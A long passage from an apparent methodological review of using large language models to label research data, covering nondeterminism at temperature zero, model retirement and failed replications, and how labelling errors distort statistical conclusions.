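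A lab that tests only one text length can wrongly conclude that its system is deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but on texts of 256 tokens it changed the gap between the two highest logits at more than half of the points.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which adds another source of variation. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, just as it can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Different parameters then process the token, which can turn the rounding error into a larger change. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can take from each batch, so other people's requests can affect which experts process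 the researcher's text. Hydari and Iqbal list routing and expert load among the causes of variation that a seed usually can't remove on a commercial service.

In many apparent reruns, the model receives different input. If an assistant searches the web, remembers earlier conversations or reads a database, the text that reaches the model may differ even when the user types the same question. A researcher can rule this out by saving the retrieved material and supplying it again.

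### Eighty answers to one prompt

According to He and Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025), concurrency, the common explanation for variation at temperature zero, is usually not the cause. A GPU has thousands of cores working at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. But this requires an operation called an atomic add, which the computation that produces a model's logits usually doesn't contain.

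The same batch gives results that match to the last bit when run twice, so concurrency is not the main cause. He and Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the batch changes because the number of other users varies from moment to moment. The server is deterministic for a given set of requests, but each user sees only one of them. He and the lab expect the same problem on ordinary processors and on Google's TPU chips. Experiments by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty support this account. As a control, they ran each text twice on its own, and the top token never changed.

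He and Thinking Machines Lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. Nowrin, in a slide presentation of the work under the same title, reports that the runs produced 80 distinct completions, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common appeared 78 times, so two random runs would have matched word for word less than 8% of the time. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

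To fix this, they rewrote the kernels for the three operations that add up many numbers: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different positions in the text) and normalisation. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

This is strong evidence for their explanation, although it comes from one prompt and one model. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running open-weight models, tested the fix on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials of the same prompt in normal mode. In deterministic mode, each test produced only one distinct output.

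### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use optimizations tailored to particular batch sizes. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with these kernels, about 61.5% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a 61.5% throughput cost, which overstates the loss, because a job that takes 61.5% longer produces about 38% less text per second.

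SGLang's version is faster. In LMSYS's own measurements, deterministic mode took 34.35% longer on average with the two better-performing attention kernels, and between 24% and 46% longer depending on the length of the texts. That average means about a quarter less text per second. Gond and colleagues tested the same mode on different hardware and found that it produced 24% to 36% less text per second, so a researcher could reasonably expect to lose a quarter to a third of the normal speed.

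Much larger figures usually come from measuring a single operation. According to Nowrin, the batch-invariant matrix kernel had only about 20% lower performance than the standard one in the original tests. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss, and *CoRun* (2026) found that a batch-invariant kernel could take up to 36.2 times as long. The gap depends on the chip and the size of the matrices, and matrix multiplication is only part of the computation.

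Gond and colleagues object that determinism slows output for everyone on the server, even if only one person needs it. With 11 requests running normally, their server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42, their alternative, generates tokens at normal speed and then checks them. Once it has a few dozen tokens, it recomputes them in a group of fixed size, so the order of addition is the same every time. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. Only requests that need determinism are checked. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Across their tests, more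 than half of requests needed no correction, and LLM-42 had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens. When every request required determinism, it still beat SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads.

| Approach | How it works | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Add in one fixed order for all requests | About 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Uses the same idea with faster software around it | About 34% more time on average |
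| LLM-42 | Generates normally, then checks the requests that need it | About 2% less text per second when one request in 11 needs it |
| 32-bit numbers | Keep more digits, so near-ties rarely flip | Roughly twice the memory and computation |

*CoRun* instead pads every batch to a fixed shape. Most standard kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape, so padding removes most of the variation without new kernels.

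Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to fix the problem through training, by penalising a model for near-ties. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed under batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the model's accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Because many answers still changed, this training can't replace a fix in the software that runs the model.

Researchers who run open-weight models can already use batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's first deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, but *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the popular program vLLM, now lists one among the models its developers have tested. For a one-off job such as scoring 5,000 reports, the slowdown hardly matters. But the fix applies only to a given set-up. Joshi and colleagues note that a different GPU, driver or software library can also change the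 low-level arithmetic, so anyone who wants to match the original output needs to know which ones the researcher used.

Users of commercial models depend on the provider for consistent output. OpenAI, for example, has offered a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that helps users notice changes in its system, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the company promised only mostly consistent output. Providers may also update a model without changing its name, and setting a seed does not prevent this.

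### Measuring agreement between runs

A researcher who can't guarantee identical output can measure how often her runs agree. Atil and colleagues (2024) proposed the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all of a given number of runs match. The comparison can use either the full text or only the answer extracted from it. "The tone is upbeat: 4" and "Score: 4" disagree as full text but agree on the extracted answer, 4. Only disagreements in the extracted answer affect the tone study's data.

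Joshi and colleagues report that even at temperature zero, accuracy on the same test could differ between runs by double-digit percentages, although the extracted answers were often much more stable than the wording. Current servers still batch requests, so the cause of this variation remains. But Atil and colleagues tested models that are now old, and today's models may not vary by the same amount.

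The total agreement rate also depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model has a 1% chance on each run of departing from its usual score for a report, independently of the other runs, two runs will agree on about 98% of reports, ten runs on about 90% and fifty runs on only about 61%. The 92% that Wang and Wang found for forward-looking statements over 50 runs therefore indicates a much more consistent model than 92% over two runs would. Readers need to know the number of runs to interpret an agreement rate.

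Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either version. If two runs each label 90% of reports correctly, their mistakes may be identical or may fall on entirely different reports. In the second case, a fifth of the labels would change between runs.

### Small changes to the question

Repeating an identical prompt tests only part of a tool's reliability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability (agreement across repeated runs of one prompt) from perturbation stability (agreement across versions of a prompt that differ only in details that shouldn't affect the answer). Psychologists similarly distinguish between giving people the same questionnaire twice and giving them two questionnaires meant to measure the same trait. A deterministic server guarantees perfect sampling stability but doesn't improve perturbation stability. The tone scores could be identical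 in every run of one prompt but change if the researcher listed the five possible scores in the opposite order.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested both kinds of stability in 18 current models. Its 544 prompts are easy for people and come in families of four closely related questions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

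The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each could get at least one answer right in every family of prompt variants. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of this fall is simple arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly will get all four right only 89% of the time. Even a low error rate produces many errors over thousands of questions. At 97% accuracy, about 150 of the 5,000 tone scores would be wrong. It's also hard to predict which ones. No family of questions was entirely beyond the best models, so a researcher couldn't just set aside the impossible kinds and do those by hand.

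These percentages don't predict error rates in research, because Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that would make a failure surprising, and most research tasks are very different from counting mugs. The pattern of errors is more useful. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. A researcher should therefore be more careful when a model reads profits from a scanned chart than when it reads them in a sentence.

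Consistency also varies widely between models. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model got at least one answer right in at least 98.5% of the families, but the least consistent model got every answer right in only 18.6%. The 12 included models built for speed as well as the most capable ones. Someone with thousands of texts to label has good reason to prefer a fast model, but a few successful trials would not reveal how inconsistent it is.

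### Whether identical output is the right aim

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab regard variation at temperature zero as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model produces a probability distribution over possible answers and that a single fixed output hides nearly all of it.

Suppose the model in the tone study gives one report a 99% chance of a "4", and another a 55% chance of a "4" and a 45% chance of a "3". At temperature zero, a deterministic server would score both reports "4" every time. If the researcher drew 20 scores for each at a temperature of 1, the first report would get nearly all 4s and the second a mix of 3s and 4s. She could then give the second report an average score of about 3.5, or ask a human coder to read it.

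In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, models that looked perfectly reliable when tested once on a standard prompt often failed when the wording or order changed. Rare but dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times. Accuracy on reasoning problems also fell when a model had to follow one fixed path, because it could no longer try several and take the most common answer. The researchers use these results to argue that a stable distribution of answers, with a stable meaning, is preferable to identical output.

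They do accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits. Gond and colleagues hold a similar view. Although they built a system for identical output, they think most uses don't need it and creative ones benefit from variety.

Leaving the rounding errors in place would not solve the problem that Joshi and colleagues describe, because the errors reveal little about how uncertain a model is. The logits for "4" and "3" in the second report would be 0.2 apart, four times the widest gap at which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw any flip in their first test. The report's score would probably never change at temperature zero, even though the model assigns a 45% probability to a different one. Running a model at temperature zero on an ordinary server can therefore leave a researcher unable to count on exact repetition and with almost no information about the model's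 uncertainty.

Seeds let a researcher sample several answers and still reproduce them. In deterministic mode, SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request and returns the same sample every time, even at temperatures above zero. The researcher could draw 20 scores for each report with 20 recorded seeds, and someone else with the same model, hardware and software could regenerate all 100,000 scores exactly. The objection from Joshi and colleagues applies to keeping only one answer per question, which many studies do because it is cheap. Drawing 20 scores costs about 20 times as much, although the researcher could save money by first doing it for a few hundred randomly chosen reports to see how much the scores vary.

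## Rerunning a study after its model has changed or been withdrawn

Rounding errors and random sampling make answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The answers can differ more when a researcher reruns a study a year or two after publication, because by then the provider may have replaced the model, shut it down or changed the software around it.

### What can change while the script stays the same

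Suppose someone wants to repeat the scoring of the 5,000 company reports and still has the original script. The script names a model, but the provider can attach that name to new weights (the model's learned parameters). Google pointed the name "gemini-flash-latest" at one model in January 2026 and at another in May. Requests for a numbered version can also be redirected. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Gemini 3.8 Flash has also answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro since 1 December. If the old script still runs, it will return scores from a different model without any error.

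Chat products such as ChatGPT also give the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives before the user's message. Users usually can't see these instructions, and the company can rewrite them without changing the model's weights. A researcher can usually write and save her own system prompt if she calls the model from a script through the provider's application programming interface (API), but not if she pastes reports into a chat window.

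A newer model or API may also no longer support the original study's settings. Many older studies set the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*, and a request that includes it now returns an error. Gemini 3.6 Flash instead ignores any temperature the user sets, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. This is worse for a rerun, because the code still specifies a temperature of zero and nothing warns the researcher that it has no effect.

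Providers also change the API itself. In May 2026, Google announced a new reply format for one of its APIs and planned to remove the old one about a month later. OpenAI scheduled a service that stored users' prompts on its servers to close on 30 November 2026. Researchers who kept their prompts only there would lose part of their method unless they copied the prompts in time.

### Two early cases

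Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; half were. The table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt told the model to reason step by step and when it asked only for a yes or no.

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
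|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped following the instruction to reason. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on this test. GPT-3.5 improved partly because it changed the order of the answer and the reasoning in its replies. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the right conclusion, so its answer was marked wrong even when its reasoning was correct. A rule for extracting answers that works for one version of a model can therefore extract the wrong answer from the next.

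Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, so a researcher who had requested the March version by name could have kept using it for as long as OpenAI offered it. At the time, OpenAI kept such versions for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*.

The same article describes how OpenAI withdrew Codex, its model for writing code. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support by Thursday. AI Snake Oil found 96 computer science preprints with Codex in their abstracts, and *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) put the number of affected papers at 100 or more. OpenAI recommended switching to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was supposed to give better programming results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. But switching models doesn't help anyone check a published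 finding. If a rerun on a newer model fails, as AI Snake Oil points out, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for access to Codex, but only for a limited period.

### How long a version lasts now

Providers now usually give more notice, but their policies differ.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Commitment to keep the weights |
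|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They return an error | For at least the company's lifetime |
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews | The standard API rejects them; some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity | None in its retirement policy |
| Google | Varies; about four weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its developer API sends some to a newer model; its cloud platform typically returns an error | None in its release notes |

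OpenAI's notice can be shorter in practice. It announced the closure of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, set for 14 January 2027, three months ahead.

A dated version of a model often stays available for one to two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its version name, and OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December, after 16 months. Some models are withdrawn much sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and was redirecting requests for it eight weeks later. Publication usually takes longer than that, so a study that used this model could become impossible to rerun before it was published. Providers' assurances about availability don't help much with planning either. On 18 September, Google said that it was not retiring its Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice, but six weeks later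 it announced that it would retire two of them.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The company acknowledges that retiring models restricts research, and hopes to make old ones publicly available again at some point. It has promised to keep the weights, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called a step beyond anything seen at other labs. But outside researchers can't use those weights to check earlier results until Anthropic restores access.

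### One rerun, failure by failure

Lars Vilhuber checks replication packages as data editor for the journals of the American Economic Association. By late 2024, he had checked more than 1,700, almost none of which used a language model. For a talk that December, he tried to rerun a script that the economist Anton Korinek had published in 2023 with an article on generative AI in economic research (Vilhuber, 2024, *Reproducibility in an AI World*). The script prompted GPT-4 for 20 short points about AI and inequality.

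| What went wrong | What Vilhuber did | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The package didn't list the versions of the software libraries it needed | Wrote a list himself, using current versions | Ordinary |
| The script stopped and waited for someone to type in an access key, although the instructions said it could read a stored one | Edited the script | Ordinary |
| OpenAI's current library no longer contained the command that the script used | Went back to an older library | Ordinary for any online service |
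| An error said that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it" | Found that his account had no credit | Billing, but a withdrawn model could look the same |
| The script ran but returned a different list | Recorded both lists | Peculiar to models |

The fourth failure was the most confusing because the same message appeared whether the user needed to pay for the model or OpenAI had withdrawn it. Vilhuber could fix the problem by paying, but if OpenAI had already withdrawn the model, no change to the script would have brought back the original results.

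The script requested a dated version, gpt-4-0613, so at least the name had not been redirected to a newer model. Both lists mention job losses, concentrated wealth and gentrification, but only the old one includes higher prices and anticompetitive practices, and only the new one includes credit scoring and farming. One run on each date is not enough to distinguish ordinary random variation from a change at OpenAI. Ten runs in 2023 would have given Vilhuber a range of lists to compare his with.

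He concluded that AI magnifies the usual difficulties with reproducibility but is not a special case. Those difficulties were already considerable. Only 31% of 8,280 replication packages from about 20 leading economics journals had a main script that runs all the others in the right order.

### Eighty-five software papers

Measuring how common these failures are requires more than one script. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers that used language models, from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. They tried to rerun those that relied on OpenAI and had shared their materials.

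| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to have complete, working materials | 18 |
| Were complete enough to rerun | 5 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Not reproduced | 3 |

Most papers failed for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Of the 85, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared materials too incomplete to repair. Eight identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 promising papers, missing files and conflicting library versions each affected six, and faulty code affected five. Withdrawn models also affected five, the only cause that Angermeir and colleagues considered specific to commercial models. A year after the conferences, half of the papers with the ACM's "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers,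 likewise found that badges don't consistently guarantee working code.

Angermeir and colleagues could run the experiments from five papers. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until it had cost $500, and counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results.

The largest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The original paper reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's translations from Python worked, but the reruns gave 46% to 55%. The paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, and Angermeir and colleagues had to build the software environment themselves, so the model may not account for the whole difference. In another study, most of the experiments had used a Codex model that no longer existed. The rest had found that adding information about a piece of code to the prompt improved the model's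 summary of it. In the rerun, the added information helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP.

The test that Angermeir and colleagues used is easier to pass when results are noisy. One of the two partly reproduced studies looked for security flaws in code. With one of its prompts, precision (the share of flagged items that really were flawed) ranged from 50% to 82% across identical runs, so almost any plausible published figure would have fallen within the range. The other study, on organising computer logs, had much more stable results. A published score of 0.881 failed the test because the reruns gave 0.896 to 0.902, a difference few readers would care about. The label "partly reproduced" therefore overstates how reproducible the first study was and understates how reproducible the second was.

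### What each remedy lets someone check

Authors can prepare for the loss of a model in several ways, and each allows a later researcher to check something different.

| What the authors do | What a later researcher can check | What remains uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Store the prompts and the model's replies | The steps from the replies to the published result, and whether the labels are accurate | Whether the model would give the same replies again |
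| Use a dated version | Whether fresh replies resemble the old ones, until the provider retires that version | The model's behaviour after that |
| Repeat the study with an open-weight model | The open-weight result, and whether the two models supported the same conclusion | The commercial model's own replies |
| Archive the weights and all the software | The whole study | Exact wording, if the hardware differs |

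Storing the model's replies is the easiest of these options. The 5,000 tone scores and their prompts fit easily in a replication package. If the model is withdrawn, a sceptic can still have experts score 200 of the reports and compare the results with the stored scores, which tests the measurement without running the model. Vilhuber also recommends saving logs as evidence that the code ran, especially when it would be expensive to rerun.

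Researchers have to trust the provider to keep a dated version unchanged. OpenAI says it won't make changes that affect the output of a fixed version. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this, but too few papers had recorded which version they used. They also suggest comparing commercial models with open ones, which half of the 85 papers had not done. They didn't test whether such comparisons make results easier to reproduce, but a comparison at least gives later researchers one result they can rerun. If the two models give different results, readers also learn at publication that the finding depends on the choice of model.

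An archive of weights also has to include the software, down to the library versions. Angermeir and colleagues packed each study into a container, which bundles the code with everything it needs to run. The weights can be harder to store. At two bytes per parameter, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Feynman experiment takes up about 470 gigabytes, and Vilhuber describes the tools for preserving anything above 200 gigabytes as still at an early stage. He also warns that Hugging Face, where many developers share open models, has no preservation policy. Academic archives such as Zenodo preserve what they hold, so smaller models are safer there.

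Open weights don't help much if researchers never controlled the machine that ran the model. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, by Higton, Tucker and Barrie, examines OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. It shows that using an open-weight model at a temperature of zero was not enough to make classifications of sentences from British party manifestos reproducible. Researchers who use such a service should at least record which company handled each request, since the hosts may run different software.

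### Open and proprietary models

Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist, thinks researchers should avoid proprietary models. In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science* (2023), he asks how another group could replicate a study without knowing whether the training data will be the same or the technology still supported. He also objects that the training texts are secret and might include private messages. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (2026), McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues make a similar case for psychology, where they want researchers to prioritise open models and standardise how they report LLM use.

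Open weights resolve only some of these objections. Anyone who has saved the weights can keep running them, and the provider can't change or withdraw that copy. But many developers release the weights without the training data, which leaves Spirling's worry about what the model was trained on unresolved.

The best argument for using a proprietary model is that it may be more accurate. Suppose the strongest commercial model agrees with expert readers on 95% of the company reports and the best open model on 88%. Of the 5,000 reports, the open model would mislabel about 600 and the commercial one about 250. Anyone could reproduce the open model's labels, but they would include those errors. If the replication package includes the commercial model's replies, readers may reasonably prefer the more accurate data. Researchers also accept other tools they can't inspect, and Vilhuber compares the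 difficulties of AI with those of existing commercial software. Some studies have to use a proprietary model because it is their subject, such as a study of the medical advice that ChatGPT gives its users.

Reruns matter because a newer model does not always do better, so an old result can't be treated as the minimum that later models will achieve. Angermeir and colleagues rejected that assumption because some results got worse in two of their five studies. GPT-4's answers about prime numbers also got worse.

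For a labelling study, the size of the accuracy gap between open and commercial models matters more than any general preference, and researchers can measure it by testing both on a few hundred expert-labelled texts. If the gap is small, the open model is the better choice because anyone can rerun it later. If the gap is large, the researcher can use the commercial model for the main result, store every reply and publish the open model's result beside it. To make this choice unnecessary, Spirling called for governments to fund open research models through large collaborations like CERN, the international particle physics organisation.

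## How errors in model-labelled data reach the statistics

A model that mislabels 250 of 5,000 company reports won't necessarily give a better estimate than one that mislabels 600. If most of the 250 errors fall on one kind of company, they can create a difference between companies that doesn't exist, whereas 600 errors spread evenly may only make a real difference harder to detect. Similarly, a scale that reads a kilogram too heavy will distort a comparison between tall and short people's weights if it does so only for tall people, but not if it does so for everyone.

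### A difference that doesn't exist

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether readers' comments are more hostile on one news site than on another. She collects 1,000 comments from each of the two sites, A and B, and has a model label every comment as hostile or harmless. On both sites, 20% of the comments are actually hostile, and the model finds 85% of those. But site B's readers are often sarcastic, and the model wrongly flags 10% of their harmless comments, compared with 5% on site A.

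| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile comments | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Hostile comments the model finds | 170 | 170 |
| Harmless comments it wrongly flags | 40 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Measured rate of hostility | 21% | 25% |
| Correct labels | 93% | 89% |

She then tests whether the 4-point gap could be due to chance. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is

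√(0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

Dividing the gap of 0.04 by the standard error gives a z of about 2.1. This is above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so she concludes that site B is more hostile. The model labelled 91% of the comments correctly, and the test output shows no sign of a problem. More data would make her more confident in the wrong answer, because with 10,000 comments from each site the gap would still be 0.04 but z would be about 6.7.

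For any group, the measured rate depends on the true rate and the two kinds of mistake:

measured rate = (share of positives found × true rate) + (share of negatives wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If a model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the errors shrink real differences but can't create one. Suppose the model catches 85% of hostile comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others on both sites. True rates of 20% and 30% would then be measured as 21% and 29%, so a 10-point difference would look like 8. Unequal error rates have much less predictable effects. With the error rates in the table, if 25% of comments were hostile on site A and 20% on site B, both would be measured at 25%, hiding the difference. If the true rates were 22% and 20%, the measured ones would be 22.6% and 25%, which reverses the order of the sites.

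According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a regression with the model's labels as the outcome gives unbiased estimates only if E[e | X] = 0, where e is the measured value minus the true value and X is the set of explanatory variables. This means the errors must average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. In the example, they average +1 point on site A and +5 on site B, which creates the false gap of 4 points.

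High accuracy doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study whose labels were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true value in 95% of samples, but they did so in only 40%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that imperfect labels can raise or lower p-values, however accurate the labels seem.

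### Choosing a model means choosing its mistakes

Even the best available models make different mistakes from one another, so *Benchmark Illusion* describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gives the examples of a lenient model, which makes an online community look safer than it is, and a model that favours neutral labels, which makes public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switches models halfway through a project could therefore reverse her conclusion without changing the analysis. Researchers may have to switch if a provider retires their model before they finish.

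In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models score the sentiment of news headlines to predict stock returns. The models disagreed substantially, and stocks on which they disagreed more later earned lower returns, especially when the company was hard for outsiders to understand. This suggests that the disagreement was not only noise, since noise unrelated to the companies would not have predicted returns.

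Letting several models vote on each label is a good way to reduce errors if the models make mistakes on different texts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested whether they do, using tweets by American legislators that people had already labelled as civil or uncivil. They compared each pair among the five best combinations of model and prompt. On average, both had mislabelled 52% of the tweets that at least one had mislabelled, whereas unrelated errors would have given about 13%. All five mislabelled the same 298 tweets, a tenth of the total, so voting could not have corrected those errors.

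Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used human labels to train RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. It got 182 of those 298 tweets right, but in a simple majority vote the five other models would have outvoted it every time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent coders.

### How often the conclusion changes

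In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such mistakes lead to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. P-hacking involves choices made after the data are collected, such as which outliers to drop, whereas LLM hacking affects the data themselves. The term also covers cases where an honest researcher happens to choose a misleading configuration.

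The team collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had human labels. The tasks included detecting humour, hate speech and misinformation, and classifying sentences from British party manifestos as economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts at a temperature of zero, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. Just under half used information that came with the dataset, such as whether a manifesto was Conservative or Labour. The rest split the texts by keyword, for example tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression:

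logit(P(y = 1)) = α + βx

Here y is the label and x records which group a text belongs to. They ran it once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, 1.4 million regressions in all. They treated the human result as correct and counted four kinds of error:

- A false positive (Type I) is a significant difference that the human labels don't show.
- A false negative (Type II) is a failure to find a difference that the human labels do show.
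- A sign error (Type S) is a significant difference in the wrong direction.
- A magnitude error (Type M) is a significant difference in the right direction but of the wrong size.

Two definitions separate bad luck from cheating. Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations, φ one of them, θ̂(φ) the conclusion it produces and θ* the correct conclusion. Then

L(φ) = 1 if θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*, and 0 otherwise

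risk = E[L(φ)], with φ drawn at random from Φ

feasibility of a wrong conclusion θ′ = 1 if at least one φ in Φ gives θ̂(φ) = θ′, and 0 otherwise

If 27 of 90 configurations give a wrong answer, an honest researcher who picks one at random has a 30% risk of error, while a dishonest one can get the answer she wants if any of the 90 produces it.

Baumann and colleagues combined the false positive, false negative and sign error rates by adding them and dividing by two. This gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The table shows the results for a few of the models.

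| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | False negatives | Sign errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, produced a false difference for about a quarter of the hypotheses that had none, and missed or reversed about 36% of the real ones. A model that labelled exactly as the humans did would have led to no wrong conclusions, because both regressions used the same texts. The smallest model did hardly better overall than random labels, which rarely produce a false difference but hide nearly every real one.

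Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average, and was within 10% of the human estimate only 2.7% of the time. The 31% figure would therefore understate the problem for studies that need to measure the size of an effect as well as detect it.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

The risk ranged from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Accurate labels lowered the risk, but not reliably. In one task based on essays, some configurations had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human coders had no significant correlation with the risk, so researchers could not use it as a guide.

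Results near the threshold of significance were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. Researchers don't normally have human labels for every text, but they can see the p-value from the model's labels, and a value near 0.05 was a warning sign there too. Some highly significant findings were also false.

Baumann and colleagues used a further regression to compare these predictors. The table gives each one's share of the variance that the regression explained.

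| Predictor of a wrong conclusion | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference to find | 56.6% |
| The labelling task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Accuracy of the labels (F1) | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included examples | 0.1% |
| How detailed the prompt was | 0.01% |

The remaining share came from interactions between accuracy, task and model. The figures for prompts do not show that wording hardly matters, because the regression explained only about 15% of the variance. It also included accuracy as a separate predictor, so any benefit a prompt had through making the labels more accurate did not count towards the figures for prompts. Baumann and colleagues point this out, and they found that small changes in wording could alter a model's accuracy considerably. They still recommend detailed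 prompts with examples, but they don't expect good prompts to remove the risk.

The choice of prompt matters more when someone is looking for a particular result. At least one configuration of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Some configuration nearly always gave the correct conclusion too, so a reader who sees the result of only one can't tell whether it is correct.

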